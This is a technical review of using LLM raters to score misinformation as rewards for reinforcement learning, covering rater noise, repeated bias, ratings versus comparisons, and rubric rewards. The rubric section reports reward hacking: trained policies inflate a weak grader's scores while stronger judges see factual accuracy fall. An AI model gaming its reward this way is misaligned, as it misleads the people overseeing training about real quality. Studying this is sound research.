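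In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three LLMs label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source. With both labels weighted equally, Qwen3 32B was right 79.4% of the time in a single run, 79.2% with sampling switched off, and 80.6% with a majority vote of three runs. The other two models followed the same pattern. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling lowers accuracy, but the drops were no larger than the normal variation between runs. It seems safer to conclude that voting improves accuracy and switching off sampling does not.

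A model may give the same answer different scores even at temperature zero. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found that averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 at temperature zero raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which would be impossible if all eight were the same. They suspect that tiny rounding differences in the hardware cause the variation.

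### How the task and the scale matter

Haldar and Hockenmaier also measured how well each rater agreed with itself over three runs, using Krippendorff's alpha.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary consistent with its source? | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Which of two conversations is better? | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

In a third task, the models rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. For both DeepSeek and Qwen3, each model's repeated ratings of the same summary agreed well on coherence and factual consistency, but very poorly on fluency. This is mildly encouraging for scoring misinformation, since factual consistency is the most closely related of the four criteria. However, the prompt included the source text, and a rater that has to judge claims from memory has less to check them against.

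In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied which scale brings LLM ratings closest to human ones. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers measured agreement between the average human rating and the average LLM rating with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls if one side scores consistently higher.

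| Scale | All six tasks | TruthfulQA only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.565 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.476 |

The task affected agreement much more than the scale did. TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common misconceptions, is the closest of the six tasks to misinformation, and its agreement was weak on every scale. With only 25 items per task, the differences between scales on TruthfulQA could easily be due to chance. Changing the temperature had little effect.

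The advantage of the 0–5 scale may not carry over to rewards. All three scales allowed fractions, so a rater could make equally fine distinctions on each. The intraclass correlation also penalizes a rater for scoring every answer too high, but this doesn't affect GRPO.

### What noise does to training

Random errors do little lasting harm to a reward model trained with the regression loss. Suppose an answer has n ratings φ₁ to φₙ with average φ̄, and the model predicts r. The loss then splits into two parts:

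$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\varphi_j-r)^2=(\bar\varphi-r)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\varphi_j-\bar\varphi)^2$$

The second part measures how much the ratings vary, and the prediction can't change it, so the loss is smallest when r equals the average rating. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.1. Real datasets often contain only one rating per answer, but a reward model gives similar answers similar predictions, so in effect it averages the ratings of similar answers.

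Averaging more ratings into φ̄ does not remove an error they all share, and the reward model learns that error as if it were correct. Noise can also bias φ̄ at the ends of the scale. If an answer deserves a 10, the rater can only err by scoring it too low, so the average comes out below 10.

In the direct route, the policy receives the noisy scores themselves. Suppose the true quality of the answers in a GRPO group has a standard deviation of σ_q = 0.5 and the rater's random error has one of σ_ε = 1. If the rater scores each answer k times and the errors are independent, the share of the variance in the averaged scores that reflects real differences is

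$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}$$

With one rating, this is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. With eight, it is 0.25/0.375, or 67%. The last column of the table shows how often the better of two answers would get the higher score if quality and error are both normally distributed.

| Ratings per answer | Share of variance that is signal | Better answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 65% |
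| 3 | 43% | 73% |
| 8 | 67% | 80% |
| 16 | 80% | 85% |

GRPO rescales the scores in every group to the same spread, so a group with 20% signal changes the policy as much as one with 80% signal. Over many groups, the random changes largely cancel out, while the correct ones add up. Noise therefore mostly makes training slower and more expensive.

The money spent on averaging is sometimes better spent on rating more answers. Eight ratings per answer multiply the signal share by 3.3 but cost eight times as much as one. If writing answers cost nothing, rating eight times as many answers once each would be better. If writing an answer costs as much as c ratings, the best number of ratings per answer is roughly (σ_ε/σ_q)√c. In this example, that is two ratings when an answer costs the same as a rating, and eight when it costs 16 times as much. Scores computed as the difference between two ratings,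 as in the textbook recipe for segments, contain more noise and would need more averaging.

### Errors that repeat

A rating can be split into three parts:

$$s_{ij}=q_i+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here q_i is the true quality of answer i, b_i is the error the rater makes on that answer in every run, and ε_ij is the random error in run j. Averaging over runs shrinks only ε. GRPO cancels b if it is the same for every answer in the group. Neither averaging nor GRPO helps when b differs between answers, so that the rater repeatedly favors one over another.

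Suppose a correct but hesitant answer about antibiotics deserves an 8, and a confident answer with a false claim deserves a 5. The rater is biased toward confident answers, so on average it gives the hesitant one a 7 and the confident one an 8. If its random error has a standard deviation of 1.5, the false answer scores higher 68% of the time when each answer is rated once. Averaging makes this wrong result more likely, raising it to 91% with eight ratings per answer and nearly 100% with a hundred.

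*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a strong case of repeated error. Two small LLMs scored each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average spread between runs | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
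| Average over-scoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |

Averaging more runs could hardly have helped, since the runs were almost identical. Subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would bring the scores closer to the human ones but leave the correlation at 0.275. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, because pairs of them correlated at 0.97 on average. The model raters did better on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. Both are far weaker than current models, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the exact numbers are weak evidence of how a modern rater would perform.

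Llama 8B's repeated ratings were among the least consistent in Girrbach's experiment but almost perfectly consistent in Tiwari's. The two studies used different prompts, scales and answers. A repeatability figure from one study may not apply to another setup, so repeatability needs to be measured for each one.

### Eight scores instead of one

Lail and Markham tested averaging on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a rater scores four answers to each question and must give the correct one the highest score. A tie counts as a failure. Averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% overall, and from 76.4% to 86.7% on questions about factual accuracy. Averaging three scores produced about 70% of the overall gain.

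Much of this gain came from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions. Accuracy rose 9.8 points while ties fell 15.9 points, so a good part of the broken ties went to a wrong answer. Averaging whole-number scores works here because the scores vary. A rater whose scores vary between 7 and 8 might average 7.3 for one answer and 7.6 for another, whereas a perfectly repeatable rater would give both a 7 every time. Averaging is a slow way to estimate the expected score, but it also works with raters that write an analysis first or don't expose their probabilities.

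Eight scores cost five times as much as one because the provider charges only once for reading the prompt. Smaller models gained even more. GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight scores, at 1.2 times the cost of a single score from the full model.

A more specific prompt also helped. For factual questions, Lail and Markham added one sentence telling the rater to focus on correct information and the absence of false claims. With eight scores, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on those questions from 86.7% to 89.1%, though a difference that small could be chance. Across all questions, the added criteria raised accuracy by 2.1 points. They didn't make the scores steadier, so they must have helped the rater tell answers apart.

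The spread of a rater's scores was only slightly better than chance at predicting which judgments were wrong, as one would expect if many errors repeat across ratings.

### Screening a rater before training

Before paying for a training run, a developer can check whether a rater's scores contain enough signal. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on a model trained at Thomson Reuters, describe such a screen. They sample several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts and have the rater score every answer repeatedly. This gives two variances: V_noise, the variance between repeated scores of one answer, and V_group, the variance between single scores of different answers to the same prompt. V_group contains both real differences and noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) follows by subtraction:

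$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{V_{\text{group}}}{V_{\text{noise}}}-1$$

In the earlier example, V_group is 1.25 and V_noise is 1, so the SNR is √0.25, or 0.5. A rater that scores at random has an expected SNR² of zero. At an SNR of 1, half of the variance is signal.

Chen and colleagues used the ratio to screen out unsuitable combinations of rater, prompt, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call. They found that it predicted whether a reward would rise during training. But a rising reward doesn't prove that the answers are better, and they stress that the screen doesn't replace comparison with experts. The ratio counts every stable difference as signal, including the one-point advantage of the confident false answer above, so a rater that reliably prefers long answers would pass.

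They handled noise more simply when they used factuality scores to build pairs of better and worse texts for another stage of training. They dropped every pair whose scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.10. This removes many pairs whose order could have been due to chance, but it also removes the pairs that would teach the model fine distinctions.

### Using disagreement between raters

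Different LLMs may repeat different errors, so averaging ratings from several models can reduce some of the bias that remains after averaging repeated runs of one model. But it doesn't always help. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model to answer medical questions, with LLM ratings as the reward. The model scored 0.296 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the rater, and 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1. Training on the plain average of the two raters' ratings gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek alone.

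The researchers then stopped training on answers on which the raters disagreed strongly. They replaced the reward of each such answer with the average of the rest of its group, which makes its advantage zero. This affected only about 5% of answers but raised the score to 0.347.

They also tried giving more weight to confident raters. They calculated each rater's expected score on a 1–5 scale and the variance of its score probabilities, and weighted the rater by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one rater puts all its probability on 2, while another splits it evenly between 3 and 5. Their expected scores are 2 and 4, their variances 0 and 1, and their weights 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5 = 2.67, compared with a plain average of 3. Training would ignore this answer anyway, because the raters disagree by two points, or 50% of the range, and the usual limit is 30%.

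Weighting alone, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini as the raters, scored 0.330, and adding the disagreement rule raised this to 0.364, the best result. However, GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned to suit its grader. On a science test with fixed correct answers, the best combination beat the best single rater by only 0.412 to 0.406.

If two raters have learned the same myth, their ratings of it will agree, and the filter will keep those wrong ratings. The filter may also drop answers on disputed topics, where the policy has the most to learn.

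### Correcting ratings with a table of typical errors

A developer who knows which mistakes a rater tends to make can correct for them. The cutoff of 71 that Pelrine and colleagues found for GPT-4 is a crude correction. *LM-mixup* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed one in the reward for a model that merges several poor training examples into a good one. The correction uses a table in which the entry T_ij is the probability that a text whose true level is i gets the rating j.

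To score a new text, the method finds the most similar texts in a collection that GPT-4o mini has already rated. It then estimates the probability of each true level i:

$$P(i)\;\propto\;p_i\prod_j T_{ij}^{\,h_j}$$

Here p_i is how common level i is overall, and h_j represents how many of the similar texts have the rating j. Suppose 70% of texts deserve a 3 and 30% deserve a 4, and the rater is generous:

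| True level | Rated 3 | Rated 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |

Three similar texts have the ratings 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.67. For level 3 the formula gives 0.7 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.067, and for level 4 it gives 0.3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.024. The probability of level 3 is therefore 73%, and the corrected score is 3.27. Unlike averaging, this correction removes part of a repeated error, because the table contains information about the rater that isn't in the scores.

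The correction depends on the table being accurate. If a developer estimates the table from how often similar texts get different ratings, it will miss any error that the rater makes on all of them. Estimating it from fact-checked texts would catch such errors, but a single table would still be inaccurate if the rater's mistakes vary by topic.

Deng and colleagues didn't test the table separately from the rest of the reward. The model they trained scored 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for a version of the same size trained only to imitate good examples. GPT-4o mini also did this scoring, so any bias it has would affect both the reward and the result. In another of their experiments, correcting the ratings used to select training data changed the final performance only slightly.

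Scoring a text for misinformation by its neighbors is also risky, because a search for similar texts, like CorVer's word counts, may not distinguish a claim from its denial. It would be safer to have the rater score the new text itself, then apply a table built from fact-checked examples to that score.

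## Training a reward model on ratings or on comparisons: HelpSteer2

A developer with a good judge can train a reward model on the judge's ratings or on its comparisons. Most studies make it hard to tell which works better, because their ratings and comparisons come from different datasets. HelpSteer2 is an exception, since the same people rated and compared the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used it for the first direct test in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Humans made all the judgments, so the results apply only indirectly to LLM raters.

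### The same answers, rated and compared

Each prompt had two answers, and three to five annotators judged them. They rated each answer on five-step scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Correctness is the rating closest to a misinformation level. Under the comparison guidelines, annotators also had to consider correctness, searching the internet when unsure and treating misleading answers as less correct.

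The ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded distinctions that didn't show up on the five-step scale.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the better of two answers a higher score. For the ratings they used the regression loss. For the comparisons they tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The plain version ignores how strong the preference is. The margin version asks for a score difference that grows with the strength m, which runs from 1 to 3. The scaled version multiplies the loss by m:

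$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -\,\text{mean of } m\,\log \Pr(y_a \succ y_b \mid x)$$

Suppose one answer is much better (m = 3) and the model scores it one point higher than the other. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13, so the margin version penalizes the model heavily even though it got the order right.

| Training data and loss | Trained from scratch | Starting from the helpfulness model |
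|---|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 | – |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons, plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The researchers conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well, as long as training uses the strength of each preference. That seems right. The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is about nine tasks, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose between versions of each model, so the gap could easily be luck.

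They also conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other, because the best model, which scored 93.7, learned from ratings first and comparisons second. In a control experiment, they converted the ratings into comparisons and used those for the second stage. That model scored 92.9, no better than the helpfulness model alone. The gain therefore seems to come from what the annotators added when they compared the answers.

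Cleaning the data mattered more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. Without these steps, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.3.

The study does not fairly test which reward model trains the better policy. An older regression model did worse as a reward than the combined model, but it was also built on an older base model.

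### Forty smaller base models

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) used the same data to train reward models from 40 smaller LLMs, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Regression on the ratings beat Bradley-Terry training on the comparisons for 37 of the 40. On RewardBench, where guessing would score 50, regression averaged 75.6 and Bradley-Terry averaged 62.6.

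This result is less decisive than it looks because the comparison models were at a disadvantage. Their data leave out pairs without a clear winner, since the Bradley-Terry loss can't use ties. After all the filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training, or about 13,500 answers, while the ratings cover about 20,000. The regression models also went through their data twice and the comparison models only once. The comparison models used the plain loss, which had also done worse than the scaled loss in Wang's study.

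Several comparison models hardly learned anything. The one based on Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6, and the researchers report that Bradley-Terry training was unstable and prone to overfitting. The study is therefore good evidence that ratings are easier to learn from than comparisons when the model and dataset are small, but much weaker evidence that ratings contain more information.

Ahrabian and colleagues expect the gap to close for stronger models, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters, but their own results give this little support. Gemma 2 9B, the best base model for regression, scored 88.1 with ratings and 72.3 with comparisons, a wider gap than average.

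### What comparisons cancel

The best argument for comparisons is that they remove differences in how raters use the scale. Xiao and Zhu also argue that a model trained to fit absolute scores may generalize worse than one trained only to predict which answer is better.

A developer can get the same cancellation from ratings by training on their differences. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \text{mean of } \big((\varphi(x,y_a)-\varphi(x,y_b)) - (r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))\big)^2$$

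If a lenient rater scores two answers 8 and 6 and a strict rater scores them 5 and 3, both differences are 2, so the targets no longer conflict. This works only if each difference comes from a single rater's scores.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyze when taking differences between ratings is better than ordinary regression. They assume that a rating is the sum of a part the reward model can learn and a shift that depends only on the prompt, for instance because the rater is harsh on medical questions. Ordinary regression has to fit the shift too, and if the model can't do that, its ranking of the answers may suffer. Taking differences removes the shift but also discards information, and when the answers to a prompt are very similar, their differences may leave little to learn from. For the linear models they study, neither method is always better, and ordinary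 regression can do better when the shifts are small.

The experiments they review also had mixed results. Training on pairs built from numerical scores worked better than regression for mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

Since GRPO ignores such shifts anyway, a reward model trained on differences would lose nothing that GRPO needs.

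### What ratings keep

Unlike plain comparisons, ratings record how much worse the losing answer is. Graded comparisons keep some of this information, but only relative to the other answer.

Comparisons also can't show that both answers are bad. In one example from the annotators' guidelines, someone asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two answers, 8 pm and 10 pm, are both wrong. Annotators had to choose "neither is valid" here, and the researchers excluded those judgments from the preference data. With ratings, both answers can get a low score for correctness.

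A model that predicts an absolute level can also be used with a threshold. The regression model's predictions usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best comparison model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A developer who wants to filter a training set by removing every text above a certain misinformation level could use the regression model but not the comparison model.

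Ratings also require fewer judgments, since eight answers need 8 ratings but 28 pairwise comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that comparing only a sample of the pairs can keep the number of comparisons proportional to the number of texts. But eight ratings already provide the differences for all 28 pairs, although tied ratings leave some pairs unordered.

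### How tone affects the judge

Whether judges compare or rate answers also affects which biases get into the data. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open LLMs with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges of paired chatbot answers. Another LLM then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the pair again, but in only 9% when they rated each answer separately from 1 to 7.

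Ratings might flip less often simply because they more often give both answers the same score. On pairs of equally good answers, the ratings tied 85–93% of the time, while the judges declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

Another of their experiments suggests that this account is incomplete. The researchers wrote answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions, then made these answers more assertive. The two larger judges rated the correct answer higher about as often as before, but they did much worse in direct comparisons, especially when the assertive answer had broken only one or two instructions.

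This is a good reason to prefer ratings for misinformation, which often uses a confident tone to seem true. A reward model trained on the comparisons would learn to reward confidence, and taking differences wouldn't help, because the tone differs between the two answers. But these judges were checking whether answers followed instructions, which they could do from the text alone, for example by noticing a missing bullet point. A judge that doesn't know whether a claim is true has less evidence to use, so tone may affect its ratings more than it did here.

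### When an LLM supplies the targets

UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, producing about a million ratings. Other researchers later turned the ratings into comparisons by averaging each answer's four scores, taking the answer with the highest average as the winner, and picking one of the other three at random as the loser. An answer could therefore win despite having the lowest truthfulness score. A developer interested in misinformation would do better to use the truthfulness ratings alone.

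Converting ratings into comparisons can also make the trained model worse. Wang and colleagues trained models on pairs of human-judged answers, without a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an LLM compares answers, the starting model scored 38.1. Training on the annotators' own comparisons raised the score to 40.4, while training on comparisons derived from their ratings lowered it to 32.6.

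A reward model trained on an LLM's judgments may also learn that LLM's biases. On difficult RewardBench tasks, the best model from Wang's study came within 2.2 points of a rival, Skywork, when people had decided which answer was better, but trailed it by 10.8 to 19.2 points when GPT-4 had decided. Skywork's training data included judgments by GPT-4, which could explain the difference. A reward model trained on one LLM's misinformation ratings therefore needs testing against fact-checkers' judgments, or at least those of a different LLM.

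*Introspective X Training* (2026) uses both ratings and comparisons. An LLM normally rates training documents one at a time, but when the documents are so similar that their ratings bunch together, it compares them in pairs instead. The researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons and divide the resulting ranking into five quality levels at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles.

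These levels only describe a document's rank within the collection. If every document were accurate, the bottom 10% would still get the lowest level. For misinformation, a developer could include some texts that fact-checkers have already rated and use them to set the cutoffs. Rating every answer first and comparing only the ones that tie would also save money.

### A trained reward model or the LLM's own scores

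The summary experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* favored direct LLM scores over a trained reward model, though the comparison was not like-for-like. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) report a result that favors trained reward models in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three small regression models on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of writing feedback, then had five people rate new feedback. For overall constructiveness, the regression models' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.38 for a group of LLM judges.

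The gap is small, and the five people agreed only weakly (an alpha of 0.31), which limits how well any model could do. The regression models had also learned from human ratings of the same kind of text. A reward model trained on an LLM's ratings would lack that advantage and copy the LLM's repeated errors.

Scoring text for misinformation also requires knowledge that story feedback doesn't. A small reward model stores fewer facts than the large LLM that supplied its training ratings, so it may score claims by their wording, as RoBERTa apparently did with PolitiFact claims. An LLM rater can also search the web for each new claim, while an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. Using the LLM's ratings directly as the reward therefore looks better for unfamiliar claims, if the developer can afford the rater calls.

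Developers still use trained reward models in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot team that trained two from Llama 3.1 70B. One learned from comparisons but scores each answer alone, and its scores guide reinforcement learning. The other reads two answers together and picks the better one. The team uses both to evaluate the trained chatbot, partly to catch reward hacking. The precaution is sensible because a trick that raises an answer's individual score may not help it win a direct comparison.

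### Predicting a distribution over levels

The regression loss treats misinformation levels as evenly spaced numbers, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use levels at all. Ordinal models use the order of the levels without assuming that the steps are equal. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, explain the standard version. The model computes one underlying score s for a text, and thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … divide the line of possible scores into levels. The probability that the text is at level k or below is

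$$P(\text{level}\le k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\zeta_k-s)}}$$

Suppose there are three levels of accuracy, with thresholds at −1 and 2:

| Underlying score | False | Half True | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| s = 3 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to maximize the likelihood of the levels in the data, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart the levels are. If raters hardly distinguish False from Pants on Fire, the model can give both kinds of claim nearly the same underlying score.

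Afsharrad and colleagues apply this to graded comparisons, where s is the difference between two answers' rewards and the levels are labels such as "slightly better". Their model learns the thresholds, so developers don't have to choose margins by hand. It predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

To score misinformation, the developer would apply the model to single texts and assign a reward to each level. With rewards of 0, 6 and 10 for the three levels, the text with s = 0 gets an expected reward of 4.9. The developer can later penalize False more heavily by lowering its reward, without retraining the reward model. Using s as the reward would be riskier, because differences in s reflect how raters assign the labels, not how harmful the errors are. "Unverifiable" doesn't fit in the order of the levels and would need a separate output.

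A distribution also shows when the model is torn. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains an LLM to give a probability for each score from 1 to 9. Its training data are comparisons, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred answer gets the higher score:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}P(i\mid y_a)\sum_{j<i}P(j\mid y_b)$$

Suppose the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for scores of 7, 8 and 9. The other answer has probabilities of 0.6 for a 3 and 0.4 for an 8, perhaps because only some raters noticed its false claim. The preferred answer then scores higher with probability 0.72, and the loss is 0.33. The other answer's expected score is 5, the same as for an answer that is certain to score 5. With the whole distribution, a developer could tell these two apart, send the one with split scores to a fact-checker,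 and use the one with the certain score as it is.

On several benchmarks, this loss beat the Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points with the same base model. Using the expected score instead of the most likely one mattered much more, because the most likely scores often tied.

Comparisons alone still don't tie scores to absolute quality, because the loss pushes the preferred answer's score towards 9 and the other's towards 1, even if both answers are false. The researchers therefore added labels that steer scores towards 1–3 for bad answers, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%.

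The labels came from an AI, with simple manual corrections. They raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of answers whose correctness can be checked, but lowered it by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench. The part of the first benchmark closest to misinformation is probably GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On GPQA, the labels changed accuracy by less than a point, and even the largest model reached only 59%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

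## A single score or a list of criteria as the reward

An instruction such as "rate the misinformation level from 0 to 10" leaves the rater to decide what counts as misinformation and how much each kind matters. A rubric settles this in advance with a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such lists make a better reward in medicine and science, so its results are only indirect evidence about misinformation ratings.

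### Four rewards from one rater

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards in one of four ways:

- **Bare score**: The rater sees the question and the answer, and rates overall quality from 1 to 10.
- **Score with a reference**: The rater also sees a good answer by a person or a stronger LLM, and rates from 1 to 10 how well the new answer compares.
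- **Weighted checklist**: The rater decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and a program combines the verdicts.
- **Score with the checklist in view**: The rater reads all the criteria, then gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10.

For the weighted checklist, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

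Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common mistakes have a weight of 0.8 and are met when the answer avoids the mistake.

Each question had its own rubric, which an LLM usually wrote from a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its rubric gives the most weight to applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. GPT-4o mini can check both criteria without knowing how to treat acidosis.

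In one comparison, the policies were trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. HealthBench grades each answer against criteria that physicians wrote for that prompt.

| Reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| Bare score | 23.9% |
| Score with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that an LLM wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that an LLM wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |

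The best reward was still a pointwise rating from 1 to 10 by the same rater that gave the bare scores, so the 12-point gain came from telling the rater what to look for.

Reference answers account for only part of the gain, since rubrics written without them also gained eight points. The rubric writer didn't have to be stronger than the rater either. When GPT-4o mini, the rater, wrote the rubrics without references, the policy scored 32.7%. One likely reason rubrics help is that the rater holds all 16 answers in a group to the same standard, while a score given without a rubric may depend on tone in one answer and completeness in the next.

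In a further test, rubrics specific to each question led to a score of 37.2%, compared with only 29.0% for a list of four general criteria, such as freedom from factual errors. Leaving out the weights or the criteria about common mistakes made little difference (37.6% and 38.4%). The 37.2% and the earlier 35.9% seem to come from nearly identical setups but differ by 1.3 points, so the one-point gap between human and LLM rubrics is probably noise.

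The checklist had a smaller advantage when the policies trained on about 20,000 other medical questions. Policies trained with the bare score reached 24.9% on HealthBench, compared with 31.6% when the rater also had a reference and 31.9% when it had the checklist. Adding up separate verdicts on the same criteria led to only 29.8%. When a different LLM wrote the rubrics, the gap between the single score with the checklist and the summed verdicts was wider, at 31.1% against 25.6%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the rater balances the criteria better for each question than fixed weights can.

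### What the grading leaves uncertain

GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench test, so a policy could raise its score by learning what that model gives credit for. This may have favored the rubric rewards, because those policies were trained with a rater that checked criteria, as the test does. GPQA avoids the problem because its questions have fixed correct answers. The best rubric reward led to a GPQA score of 38.6%, compared with 34.1% for the bare score, but the higher figure had a standard deviation of 4 points over four runs, so this is only weak evidence for rubric rewards.

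Later work from the same company, Scale AI, gives more reason for caution. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. The two agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, and most of GPT-4o mini's errors gave credit that the stronger models denied. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on GPT-4o mini's verdicts. On a hard part of HealthBench, GPT-4o mini's score for the policy rose to 72%, while a stronger model's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* may therefore be smaller than they look.

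A better rater doesn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with a rater that agreed with the stronger models on 92% of criteria. Judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who didn't see it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct. Many criteria reward an answer for including something, so adding claims can raise the score, and a false claim that the rubric's author didn't anticipate doesn't lower it.

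Rubrics can reward misinformation. One science question in Gunjal's dataset asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The LLM that wrote the rubric assigned 4 of the 24 points to explaining how immulcifiers work. An answer could earn those points by inventing an explanation, but might miss them if it identified the mistake.

### A rubric for misinformation

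Suppose a chatbot answers the question about antibiotics and colds like this: "A virus causes the common cold, but a short course of antibiotics will clear it up sooner. The CDC recommends antibiotics for some sinus infections, which often start as colds. Rest and fluids ease the symptoms." The CDC is the US public health agency, and what the answer reports about it is accurate. A developer could replace the request for a misinformation level with five criteria whose weights add up to 10:

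| Criterion | Weight | Applies? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False central claim: says that antibiotics cure or shorten colds | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| False detail: gets any other fact wrong | 2 | No | 0 |
| Missing context: doesn't mention side effects or antibiotic resistance | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Unsupported certainty: presents something as certain without good evidence | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Misused source: cites a source for something it doesn't support | 2 | Yes | 2 |

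The misinformation level is 8, so the reward is 2. A rater without the list of criteria might give the answer a 6, because two of its three sentences are accurate on their own. It could easily miss that the sentence about the CDC supports a claim the CDC doesn't make.

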